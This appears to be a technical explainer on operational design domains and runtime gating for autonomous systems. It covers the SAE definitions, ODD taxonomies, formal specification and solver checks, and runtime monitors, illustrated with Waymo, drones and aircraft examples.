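# Operational design domains and runtime gating: restricting an autonomous AI system by the state of its environment

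## What is an operational design domain, and what does it mean to gate an AI system by its environment?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work. For a car, these are usually certain road types, speeds, geographic areas and weather. Runtime gating enforces such limits while the system operates. A classifier judges the state of the environment, and its output determines whether the system may act fully, within limits or not at all. Both ideas have developed mainly around automated driving, but engineers also use them elsewhere. For example, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) models the domain of an automatic train.

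Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, files its operational design domain with California's regulators. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, and all rain and fog. The only weather that rules out driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025), Nuro's vehicles had approval in March 2025 for light to moderate fog at 25 to 35 mph. Mercedes-Benz had approval for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph, but not in heavy fog or on flooded highways. A domain is defined for a particular system, so a thick fog over San Mateo County, where both Waymo and Nuro had permits, was inside Waymo's domain and outside Nuro's.

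Waymo's cars are often allowed to do less on a given day than the filing permits. The company reserves the right to restrict operations at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. On November 23, 2026, it suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), although its filed domain includes all rain. The filing also includes freeways, but the DMV had barred driverless Waymos from them on November 11, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ODD is an outer limit, and a separate mechanism, the gate, determines how much of it is available at a given moment.

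### The SAE definition

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. An ODD consists of the "operating conditions" for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. The definition's open-ended list of examples includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. ASAM, a non-profit that writes technical standards for the car industry, reproduces the 2021 wording.

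The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, used the term "driving mode" for a type of vehicle operation, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the revised edition, made ODD the preferred term for many of the same uses. It also widened the idea beyond manoeuvres. Its examples include a system that works only on a particular military base, only below 25 mph or only in daylight.

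Because the definition includes the words "or feature", a car may have more than one ODD, such as one for a motorway feature and another for a parking feature. ASAM adds that each feature has exactly one ODD, so a motorway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both.

Some researchers find the definition inadequate. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and does not relate the ODD to the wider world it is part of. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy and report a gap between its terms and what its audience understands, but concede that it is hard to propose a clearly better replacement.

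### Who must respond when the domain ends

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles of the human and the machine. At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises, so the driver is already responsible if the car leaves the domain. From Level 3 upwards, the machine is an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, so someone or something has to take over when the car reaches the edge of the domain.

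That response is the fallback. In ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of the 2021 text, the fallback is needed when the vehicle leaves its ODD or a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. Who performs it depends on the level of driving automation.

| Level | Who drives inside the domain | Who responds when the domain ends |
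|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Human driver, with assistance | The same driver |
| 3 | Automated driving system | A person who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Automated driving system | The system itself |
| 5 | Automated driving system | No such exit: the domain covers every road and condition a human driver could manage |

At Level 3, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person to take over. If nobody responds, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. A Level 4 system cannot count on a person to take over, so it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. ISO/SAE define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

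These duties make Level 3 systems harder to sell. The manufacturer is liable while the system drives, so it has a reason to keep the domain narrow, which makes the system less attractive to buyers. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes German systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and deactivated regularly. Until recently, they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. BMW is discontinuing its system in the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models.

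### Four domains that are easy to confuse

Discussions of ODDs involve four different sets of conditions:

- The **operational domain** is everything vehicles may meet in the world: terrain, roads, weather, traffic.
- The **operational design domain** is the part of it for which engineers designed a particular system.
- The **target operational domain** is the set of conditions the system may meet where its operator means to deploy it. BSI (2023), the British standards body, notes that it may contain conditions outside the ODD.
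- The **current operational domain** is the set of conditions around the system now.

Even specialists use these terms interchangeably. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. OpenODD, a modelling standard that ASAM (2025) released that April, distinguishes all four.

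A small example from Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* shows the difference. It describes the world by only two attributes, road type (motorway, regional, rural) and time of day (day, night), so the operational domain has 3 × 2 = 6 members, from (motorway, day) to (rural, night). We can extend Shakeri's example with a system that engineers design for motorways by day and a haulage firm that wants to run it on a motorway around the clock. The ODD is then {(motorway, day)}, and the target domain is {(motorway, day), (motorway, night)}. At 11 p.m. the current domain is (motorway, night), which is not in the ODD, so the system should not be driving.

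The firm could have predicted this by subtracting the ODD from the target domain. That leaves (motorway, night), a condition that the trucks will meet every evening and that the gate must catch each time. Other gaps are harder to find. A flooded motorway at noon still counts as (motorway, day) because the model has no attribute for water. Adding one fixes that case but leaves others, and ASAM accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover every occurrence in the world. Waymo's California filing has a gap of this kind, since it excludes snow and ice but does not mention standing water.

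Shakeri therefore separates the ODD, which may be an infinite set of situations, from its specification, which is a finite list of statements about attributes, such as "motorways only", "no pedestrians" and "at most 60 km/h". The statements can be written in prose or in a machine-readable format, and they are all that a gate can check.

### From a domain to a gate

Writing down an ODD does not by itself restrict the system. Under University of York guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, a developer who declares an ODD commits to a vehicle that operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a person or by reaching a minimal risk condition. The gate connects detection to response, and it has three steps.

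1. The system collects observations, *o*: camera images, a map position, a weather forecast.
2. A state classifier assigns them to one of a fixed set of classes, *c*(*o*), such as "clear road", "dense fog" or "flood risk". The classifier may be a trained model or a simple rule.
3. The gate looks up the set of actions permitted in that class, *A*(*c*(*o*)), and the system may choose only from this set.

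Either people or software can carry out these steps. In Waymo's November pause, the observations included storm forecasts, the class was something like "heavy rain with flood risk", and the permitted set contained no passenger trips. The DMV's freeway order changed only the lookup, so that "freeway" no longer permitted driverless operation in any weather. The Robot Report noted that California's 2026 rules authorise the department to impose targeted limits by location, speed and weather.

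The permitted sets fall into three modes. In full mode, the system may take every action its makers designed it for. In restricted mode, it may take only a listed subset. For example, after the order, Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on California's city streets. In disabled mode, the AI function is off and a fallback has control. Waymo's driving system tends to slow down as fog thickens, but this is not a restriction in this sense because the system sets the speed itself, within full mode. A speed cap that the driving software could not override would be a restriction imposed by a gate.

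Disabling an AI system that controls a moving machine does not stop the machine. If a car's driving software shuts off at 100 km/h, something still has to steer and brake, whether a person, a simpler controller or a pre-planned stopping manoeuvre. ISO/SAE treat driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback. They also allow an automated driving system to operate briefly outside its ODD while it performs the fallback, perhaps at limited speed. For example, a Level 4 car whose ODD excludes ice has to drive on any ice it meets for long enough to stop.

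### Two ways to be wrong

The gate acts on the classified state *c*(*o*), which can differ from the true state *s*. It therefore permits *A*(*c*(*o*)), whereas a perfect gate would permit *A*(*s*). A classification error matters here only if it changes the set of permitted actions. For example, mistaking drizzle for steady rain does no harm if both classes permit the same actions.

A missed restriction is an error in which the gate permits an action that it should not allow given the true state of the environment. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current carried it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather reported in *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The car should not have entered that road, but the system did not stop it.

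A needless restriction is the opposite error, in which the gate withholds an action that the true state would have allowed. Waymo told AccuWeather that it may pause operations "out of an abundance of caution" during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible. If the streets stay passable, the pause was needless in this sense, though it may still have been the right decision given what was known at the time. Needless restrictions are also harder to count, because a ride that could have gone ahead safely leaves little trace, whereas a car in a creek makes the news and prompts a recall.

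### The environment and the system's own condition

Gating by the environment restricts a system when its surroundings are not of a kind it was built for. A system may also restrict itself because of its own condition. In one ISO/SAE example, a Level 3 system made for freeway traffic jams is working properly but prompts the human to take over when it comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. In another, a system prompts the human to take over because a radar sensor has failed and it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, even though the road may be ordinary.

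Gating a system by its confidence differs from gating it by its environment. Many AI models estimate how likely each output is to be right, and a gate can withdraw permission when that estimate drops. Such a gate works only if the estimate drops when the model is likely to be wrong. A car with working sensors and a high confidence score can still drive into deep water if its model misclassifies the surface as wet asphalt.

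Real systems combine these checks because each misses cases that another can catch. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition both when it leaves its ODD and when a relevant part fails. In the notation above, the system may take only actions that lie in both the set its surroundings permit and the set its own condition permits. In practice, the two kinds of check overlap. Dense fog, for example, is a state of the environment that also reduces how far a camera can see, so one engineer may write it into the ODD as a weather limit while another relies on a check of the camera's range.

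## How is an operational design domain written so that a machine can check it?

Nuro's California permit covers light to moderate fog. A regulator can use that description, but software needs a measurable quantity, a unit and a threshold between moderate and dense fog. Standards bodies supply the quantities and units in taxonomies, which are structured lists of the conditions a vehicle may encounter. Developers choose values from these lists and combine them into rules that a computer can evaluate as true or false.

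### A shared list of conditions

Much of the current vocabulary comes from PAS 1883, a British specification that BSI published as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). Its taxonomy has three branches.

| Branch | What belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in place | Road type, lane width, junctions, school zones, state of the road surface |
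| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity | Wind in m/s, rain in mm/h, night as less than 1 lux, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density, cyclists, animals, the vehicle's own speed |

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, keeps these branches and adds requirements for the format of a definition, including objective boundaries and conditional rules. Under both documents, naming a general attribute includes everything beneath it. A developer who lists "rainfall" has therefore included cloudbursts, which BSI puts at more than 100 mm/h. If the system can cope only with light rain, the entry must specify rainfall below 2.5 mm/h. ISO treats zones the same way, so a listed zone includes everything inside it except what the definition expressly excludes.

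BSI classifies flooded roads and standing water as road surface conditions, under scenery. A developer who works through only the weather branch will find rain, wind and snow but no floods. The vocabulary has included standing water since 2020, but Waymo's California filing omits it.

Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because the list is the same for every vehicle, whereas an ODD changes whenever engineers change a sensor. In Shakeri's view, both documents describe the operational domain. They list attributes of the environment, and each developer still has to specify which combinations of values its vehicle is designed to handle.

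The taxonomies are written in prose, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that they offer no standard way to exchange a definition between programs. ASAM's OpenODD 1.0 provides a common data model for this purpose. Developers can write a definition in YAML (a plain-text format of names and values), in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's test-scenario language, and can translate it between these formats. The model expresses a domain as modular rules that include or exclude conditions. It also describes the current operational domain, so the two can be compared using the same vocabulary.

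Skoglund and colleagues wrote ISO's taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the developer has to choose. Checks like these catch mistakes in the definition before any vehicle uses it.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A definition also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't list. Unlisted conditions are outside the domain if the definition is restrictive and inside it if the definition is permissive. An empty restrictive definition therefore permits nothing, while an empty permissive one permits every condition in the taxonomy.

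The text of a domain can have opposite meanings depending on whether conditions it does not mention are excluded (a restrictive reading) or allowed (a permissive reading). BSI prints two versions of a domain for the Capri project, an off-road trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist version marks icy and flooded surfaces "No". The prose version allows mirages, snow, standing water and wet roads, and does not mention ice or floods. Read restrictively, the prose excludes both, as the checklist does, but a permissive reading lets the vehicles drive on ice and into floodwater.

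ASAM's 2021 concept paper for OpenODD gives an example of a condition missing from the taxonomy itself, in which the rain classes run from low to thunderstorm and someone later adds "cloudburst". A restrictive domain that allows only low and medium rain still excludes cloudbursts. A permissive domain includes them until someone excludes them by name, which the developer could not do before the term existed. A routine update to a shared vocabulary can thus widen the domain of a car that nobody has modified or retested. ASAM recommends the restrictive mode as the overall setting, though individual statements can still work by exclusion. Permissive definitions are mainly useful for very wide domains, where listing everything permitted would take too long.

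Restrictive wording is less safe when software applies it than when a person does. Read restrictively, the earlier motorway-by-day domain excludes a flooded motorway because floods are not listed, and a human assessor who reads the definition must apply that exclusion. A program with no attribute for water still returns "inside". It can apply the exclusion only if some other component reports that an unlisted condition is present.

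### A worked example

A restrictive domain might have five attributes: road type, light, rainfall, water on the road and vehicle speed. The developer permits driving on motorways and A-roads in daylight, with rainfall below 7.6 mm/h (the top of BSI's "moderate" band) and no standing water. The speed limit is 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain, a conditional rule ISO uses as an example. BSI's earlier version used the same numbers in miles per hour, which shows why ASAM's concept paper makes units compulsory.

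In logic, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the domain is:

(road = motorway ∨ road = A-road) ∧ light = day ∧ rain < 7.6 ∧ water = none ∧ (rain = 0 → speed ≤ 70) ∧ (rain > 0 → speed ≤ 40)

An "if … then" statement is false only when its condition holds and its consequence does not. Suppose two cars are on the same motorway at noon, in 3 mm/h of rain with no water on the road, one travelling at 38 km/h and the other at 60 km/h.

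| Rule | Car at 38 km/h | Car at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway or A-road | True | True |
| Daylight | True | True |
| Rain below 7.6 mm/h | True | True |
| No water on the road | True | True |
| If dry, at most 70 km/h | True (it is not dry) | True (it is not dry) |
| If raining, at most 40 km/h | True | False |
| Whole domain | Inside | Outside |

The domain includes motorways, moderate rain and speeds of 60 km/h, but not all three together, so the faster car is outside it. A checklist with one row per attribute would have passed this car, and BSI warns that tables may fail to capture such dependencies. The car can return to its domain by slowing to 40 km/h, because it controls its speed directly. If the rain reached 8 mm/h, the car would be outside the domain at any speed.

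### Checking a domain with a solver

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this translation. The tool reads a domain and the current situation in YAML, converts both into logical statements and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 searches for values that make all the statements true at once. It returns "SAT" if such values exist and "UNSAT" if none can.

The main example is a parking assistant. Its supported conditions are a parking lot longer than 12 metres and a curve. Its unsupported conditions are a surface with puddles or snow, combined with a position on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The domain is written *supported* ∧ ¬*unsupported*, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The situation being checked is a 13-metre lot on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. It meets both the supported and the unsupported conditions, so the solver returns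 UNSAT, which means the situation is outside the domain.

When the solver is given no current situation, it checks the domain itself for contradictions. If one rule required the lot to be longer than 12 metres and another required it to be shorter than 10, the solver would return UNSAT because no situation could satisfy both. The check is useful when several teams contribute rules to one definition.

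When a reading is missing, SAT means only that the situation could be inside the domain. If the parking assistant has no value for its location, the solver can fill in any location, including one away from the shoulder, so it returns SAT even if the car is on the shoulder. A gate that permitted operation on this result could miss a restriction when a sensor fails. To establish that the situation must be inside the domain, engineers would test whether it could satisfy the negated domain, ¬(*supported* ∧ ¬*unsupported*), and permit operation only if the solver returned UNSAT.

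Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 unit tests that compare the tool's translations with expected outputs. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a domain with 6 variables and another with 1,000, and total running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The tool also worked on a car manufacturer's confidential specifications, which the researchers could not publish. These results concern the step from text to logic. They do not show whether the domain was well chosen or whether the description of the present situation is accurate, since the solver accepts whatever values it receives. Rafie and colleagues left full alignment with the final OpenODD format to future work.

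### Vague words and missing measurements

A program can't rely on the label "heavy rain" alone because its definition varies. BSI suggests 7.6 to 50 mm/h and lets developers choose other bands, while one example in ASAM's concept paper uses more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm/h with large drops is therefore moderate under BSI's suggested bands but heavy under ASAM's example. Another ASAM example defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm, so 6 mm/h of fine drops is neither light nor heavy under the two ASAM definitions. A permissive domain that excludes only heavy rain would include that weather, but a restrictive domain that lists only light rain would exclude it.

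A numeric limit can still be ambiguous. Rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI requires developers to state the period and area to which a rate applies. A rain gauge may report an average over one minute, while a weather radar may report an average over a grid cell. The rain falling on the car can be much heavier than either figure. ISO also lets developers add a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, and the program must then track time as well as intensity.

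Some attributes have no suitable instrument on the vehicle. BSI grades snowfall by how far a person can see through it, with more than 1 km counted as light and less than 500 metres as heavy. It acknowledges that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so the same fog may affect a camera and a radar differently. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside its domain, but it does not cover the requirements for monitoring them. Some of the information can come from outside the vehicle, such as the map data described in NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), which alert a system to legal and environmental limits along its route. The next section explains how a running system combines such inputs.

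### Interactions and gaps in the taxonomy

Rules about single attributes are easy to write, but there are far more combinations to consider. With ten attributes of four values each, a developer has 40 single values to judge, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples. BSI advises developers to consider combined effects, such as a high rainfall rate with a strong breeze, but they cannot determine from its taxonomy which combinations matter for their vehicle.

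Merging domains can also permit combinations that none of the original domains allowed. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, one domain covers highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and another covers urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. Merging the lists attribute by attribute would permit driving on a highway at 130 km/h in rain. ASAM's merged version avoids this by allowing rain only on urban roads and keeping a separate speed range for each road type.

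Other conditions are missing because the people who wrote the taxonomy had a different machine in mind. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* that road taxonomies do not suit farm machines. Driving on a farm usually serves another task, such as threshing or seeding, which sets its own limits on speed, path and timing. Soil, crop type and growth stage matter too. They therefore add a layer for the work process and repeatedly compare the written domain with test scenarios to find omissions. BSI and ISO both allow such extensions, but someone has to notice the gap first. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* warns that developers may leave an omitted condition out of their safety work altogether, and the vehicle may then meet a hazard that nobody anticipated.

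### Deriving a domain from data

An alternative is to let records of past operation define the domain. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do this for cases where experts cannot write down all the relationships in advance. Each recorded state, such as a combination of speeds and altitudes, becomes an anchor point *xᵢ*. Around it the method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, whose height αᵢ(*x*) is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into one score, the affinity:

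α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(*x*))

A state *x* is inside the domain if its affinity exceeds a threshold ζ. If two anchors each contribute 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The width of each bump depends on the distance to the nearest other anchor, so isolated records get narrow bumps and have little influence. If engineers have examples of states known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks nearby bumps until the affinity at those states falls below a set limit. The method sets ζ using records held back from the construction, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar future states.

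A simpler method would be to enclose all the records in a convex hull, the multidimensional equivalent of a stretched rubber band. But if the records form a crescent, the hull also includes the empty space inside the curve.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 anchor points for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The true domain was already known, so they could generate a million test states for each part and count how many the method classified correctly. They set ζ to exclude 10% of states like those on record, which gave a value of 0.9923 for the vertical part. At that value, a state whose neighbours are each at 0.5 would need eight of them to pass.

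| Result at that threshold | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted states that were truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of truly inside states that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

As a gate, this domain would produce few missed restrictions and many needless ones. A gate that accepted every test state would have been right only 79% of the time for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. The domain rejected about two-fifths of the valid vertical states and more than half of the valid horizontal ones, mostly because the records did not cover large parts of the true domain. These shares depend on how the researchers generated the test states, half of which they drew evenly from the whole parameter range. An aircraft that mostly revisited recorded conditions would face fewer needless restrictions.

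They also removed a region from the vertical data and tested points inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of these points, and the kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%. When they supplied examples from the region as known outside points, the kernel method's error rate fell to 0.55%.

The method's main weakness is that frequent conditions are not necessarily safe. It includes recorded states that were dangerous but happened to end well, and it leaves out safe states that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues did not test what happens when conditions shift after development or when engineers mislabel records. They present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. Someone still has to choose which attributes to record, and a domain built only from speed and altitude cannot exclude flights with ice on the wings.

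### Sensor readings and physical conditions

A domain built from recorded data also depends on what the sensors can distinguish. Christensen and colleagues model each reading as *y* = *f*(*x*, ω), where *x* is the physical state and ω is random noise. Different physical states can give the same reading. In one of their examples, the state consists of two quantities between 0 and 1, and the data contain only the difference between them. The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give a reading of 0. If the first is safe and the second is not, no boundary drawn through the readings can separate them.

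Noise has the opposite effect because it can make one physical state give many readings. A dirty lens may make a clear road look foggy, so a boundary in image data would exclude a road that a limit in metres of visibility would include. The records in the aircraft test were state vectors with known ranges, which kept them much closer to the physical conditions than raw camera images are.

On a flooded street, the physical limit might be a water depth of a few centimetres, but a camera records the light reflected from the surface. If shallow and deep water look alike, moving the threshold to catch more cases of deep water will also restrict the system more often in shallow water, and moving it the other way will miss more deep water. To tell them apart, the system needs another measurement that varies with depth, such as a reading from a roadside water gauge.

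## How does a running system tell whether it is inside its domain?

A running system must identify the conditions around it and compare them with its written domain, and either step can fail. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which develops a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs, makes a separate claim for each step. The truck must classify the attributes correctly, and it must recognise that it has left the domain when the observed values fall outside the permitted ones. According to the paper, developers cannot prevent every exit on open roads.

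Engineers use five main methods, often in combination.

| Method | Input | Output | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Map, position, vehicle sensors, weather feed | Inside or outside | Conditions with no attribute or no sensor |
| Stream monitor | The same readings as time-stamped streams | Warning or violation messages | The same, plus mistakes in linking signals to attributes |
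| Learned monitor | The last few observations | Alarm or no alarm | Situations absent from the simulations |
| Out-of-distribution detection | An image, or a model's internal values | Familiar or unfamiliar | Familiar-looking inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Vision-language model | A camera image and a list of conditions | Names of the conditions present | Fine detail and anything out of view |

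### Comparing measurements with written limits

The simplest monitor checks live values against rules such as "road = motorway" and "rain < 7.6 mm/h". A satellite position matched to a map gives the road type, wheel sensors give the speed, and a weather feed or an on-board sensor gives the rainfall. The monitor returns "inside" only if every rule holds. Its inputs differ in age and precision. The speed reading may be milliseconds old and the weather report ten minutes old, while the map may predate last week's roadworks.

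In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) wrote limits of this kind for an automated valet parking system. They started from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traced it back to measurable conditions. Fog, for example, has five visibility bands, from above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. They then refined the limits from simulated runs using decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

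Such refined rules can contradict each other, so someone has to check them. Two of the published rules apply to the same lighting, fog and sun angle. One puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, and the other puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm/h. Under those conditions, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather is both outside and inside the domain. A solver like the one Rafie and colleagues used could find this conflict before the rules are used in a vehicle.

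A monitor can also calculate a limit from its measurements. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, turned rainfall into a speed limit. Rainfall determines the depth of water on the road, which determines the friction coefficient μ. It also shortens the distance *D* at which lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, can detect an obstacle. The monitor looks for the speed *v* at which the car could just stop within that distance:

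(*v* + ρ*a*)² / (2μ*g*) + *v*ρ + ½ρ²*a* = *D*

Here ρ is the response time, *a* is the car's maximum acceleration and *g* is gravitational acceleration. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates throughout the response time and only then brakes. The final limit also accounts for traffic rules and the speed at which the tyres would start to float on the water.

| Rain | Lidar range | Friction coefficient | Speed limit |
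|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 m | 0.80 | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 mm/h | 90 m | 0.41 | 41 km/h |
| 8 mm/h | 105 m | 0.378 | 43 km/h |
| 16 mm/h | 120 m | 0.348 | 47 km/h |

In this table, the road gets more slippery as the rain gets heavier, as expected, but the lidar range grows. A gate that used the table would let the car speed up as light rain turned into heavy rain. The ranges come from an experiment in which the lidar received a weaker reflection from a car in light rain than in heavy rain, which may be due more to the test set-up than to rain in general. Yu and colleagues then showed in simulation that a car slowed down when light rain began. The simulation tests only whether the car obeys the limit, so the limit itself could still be wrong.

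Some monitors return a probability instead of a yes or no. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities that also includes evidence about the model's data, robustness and testing. The network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly in those conditions and how uncertain that estimate is. Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* describes a Bayesian monitor that runs on the road and starts from failure probabilities found in pre-release testing. A gate that uses either monitor still needs a threshold at which to act.

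### From a domain model to a stream monitor

A stream monitor continuously checks time-stamped data against its rules. RTLola, from the German research centre CISPA, is a formal language for writing such monitors. Each RTLola statement has one exact meaning, so engineers can run the same specification on recorded logs or on board an aircraft.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Clausthal University of Technology automated most of the process of turning a domain definition into an RTLola monitor.

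1. In a graphical tool, an engineer builds a tree of the environment, the fixed objects and the moving ones, and gives each attribute a range. The engineer then selects narrower ranges as the operational design domain of the machine-learning component.
2. The tool exports these ranges as a YAML file. For a drone's altitude, the file contains limits of 20 and 50 metres and warning bounds of 25 and 45 metres.
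3. A script turns each bound into a trigger, which is a condition that produces a message when it becomes true.
4. An engineer links each attribute to a signal in the aircraft's data. This step is still manual.

The fourth step is a likely source of mistakes because the domain gives altitude above the ground, while the drone's autopilot records altitude above sea level, in millimetres. In the published example, the triggers report a violation below 200 or above 230 metres and a warning below 205 or above 225. These numbers are the original bounds plus 180 metres for the ground's height above sea level. A reading of 227 metres therefore means the drone is 47 metres above the ground, which produces a warning but no violation.

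The fixed offset is valid only over flat terrain. If the ground rises to 210 metres along the route, the same reading of 227 means the drone is 17 metres up, below its lower limit, but the monitor would still show it close to its upper limit. In later flight tests, the German team avoided this error by subtracting the terrain height at the drone's current position, taken from an elevation map.

Torens and colleagues ran the monitors on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737-200 that a script pushed out of its domain. The monitors reported the violations. These runs tested the translation from model to trigger, but did not measure how often such a monitor would be wrong in service.

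Streams also allow rules about time. In the later flight tests, one monitor started a timer at each waypoint and reported that the drone took too long to reach the fourth. No single position reading could have revealed this, because the drone stayed on its planned path.

An engineer can use a formal language to write "cobblestone" into a domain, but a sensor may be unable to tell cobblestone from concrete. Some labels, such as "light rain", can be defined by measurements, but others, such as "urban environment", need several sensors or outside information. Torens and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning component cannot be used safely if no sensor can determine an attribute or if the sensor fails. A gate should therefore treat a missing value as "outside" the domain.

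### A flight test of domain monitoring

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, measured how much a domain monitor helps. Their example is an air taxi that must not land while someone is on the landing pad. A neural network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera, and if it finds anyone, the aircraft has to abort the landing.

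The team used the training images and engineering judgement to set the domain of the person-detection network. The domain covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a marked part of an airfield. The aircraft's own limits are wider, at 0 to 100 metres and up to 15 m/s, so it can fly safely in conditions where the network is unreliable.

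In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first flight. They deliberately took some flights out of the domain, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
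|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the domain only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector was far more reliable inside its domain, though the size of the difference depends on how many extreme flights the team chose to make. Even inside the domain it missed 13% of the mannequins. A domain monitor gives no warning of these misses because altitude, speed and camera angle are within limits. The detector can process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft would have many chances to detect a mannequin, but successive images of the same scene may produce the same mistake. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. In their design, a pilot receives the warning and decides what to do.

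### Learning a monitor from counterexamples

Written limits help little when nobody knows where the boundary lies or when the important conditions are too hard or expensive to measure during operation. Hazem Torfah and colleagues therefore developed a way to learn a monitor from simulated failures. Cluitmans (2025) restates the algorithm and tests a variant in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*.

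The algorithm defines a domain by outcomes instead of listed conditions. It needs a safety rule φ, such as "the car does not collide", and a prediction horizon of *d* time steps. Let σ be the sequence of observations so far and τ any full history of the system that could have produced them. Then σ is inside the domain if τ followed by any continuation of *d* steps still satisfies φ. The monitor receives only the last few observations and returns 1 for "inside" or 0 for "alarm". It learns in a loop:

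1. Simulate many runs of the system in varied scenes.
2. Cut each run into short windows of observations, and label each window by whether the system breaks the safety rule *d* steps later.
3. Train a classifier, here a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.
4. Run new simulations with the monitor switched on, so that an alarm triggers the fallback.
5. Collect the counterexamples, meaning windows where the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a violation.
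6. Add them to the data, retrain the classifier and repeat until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

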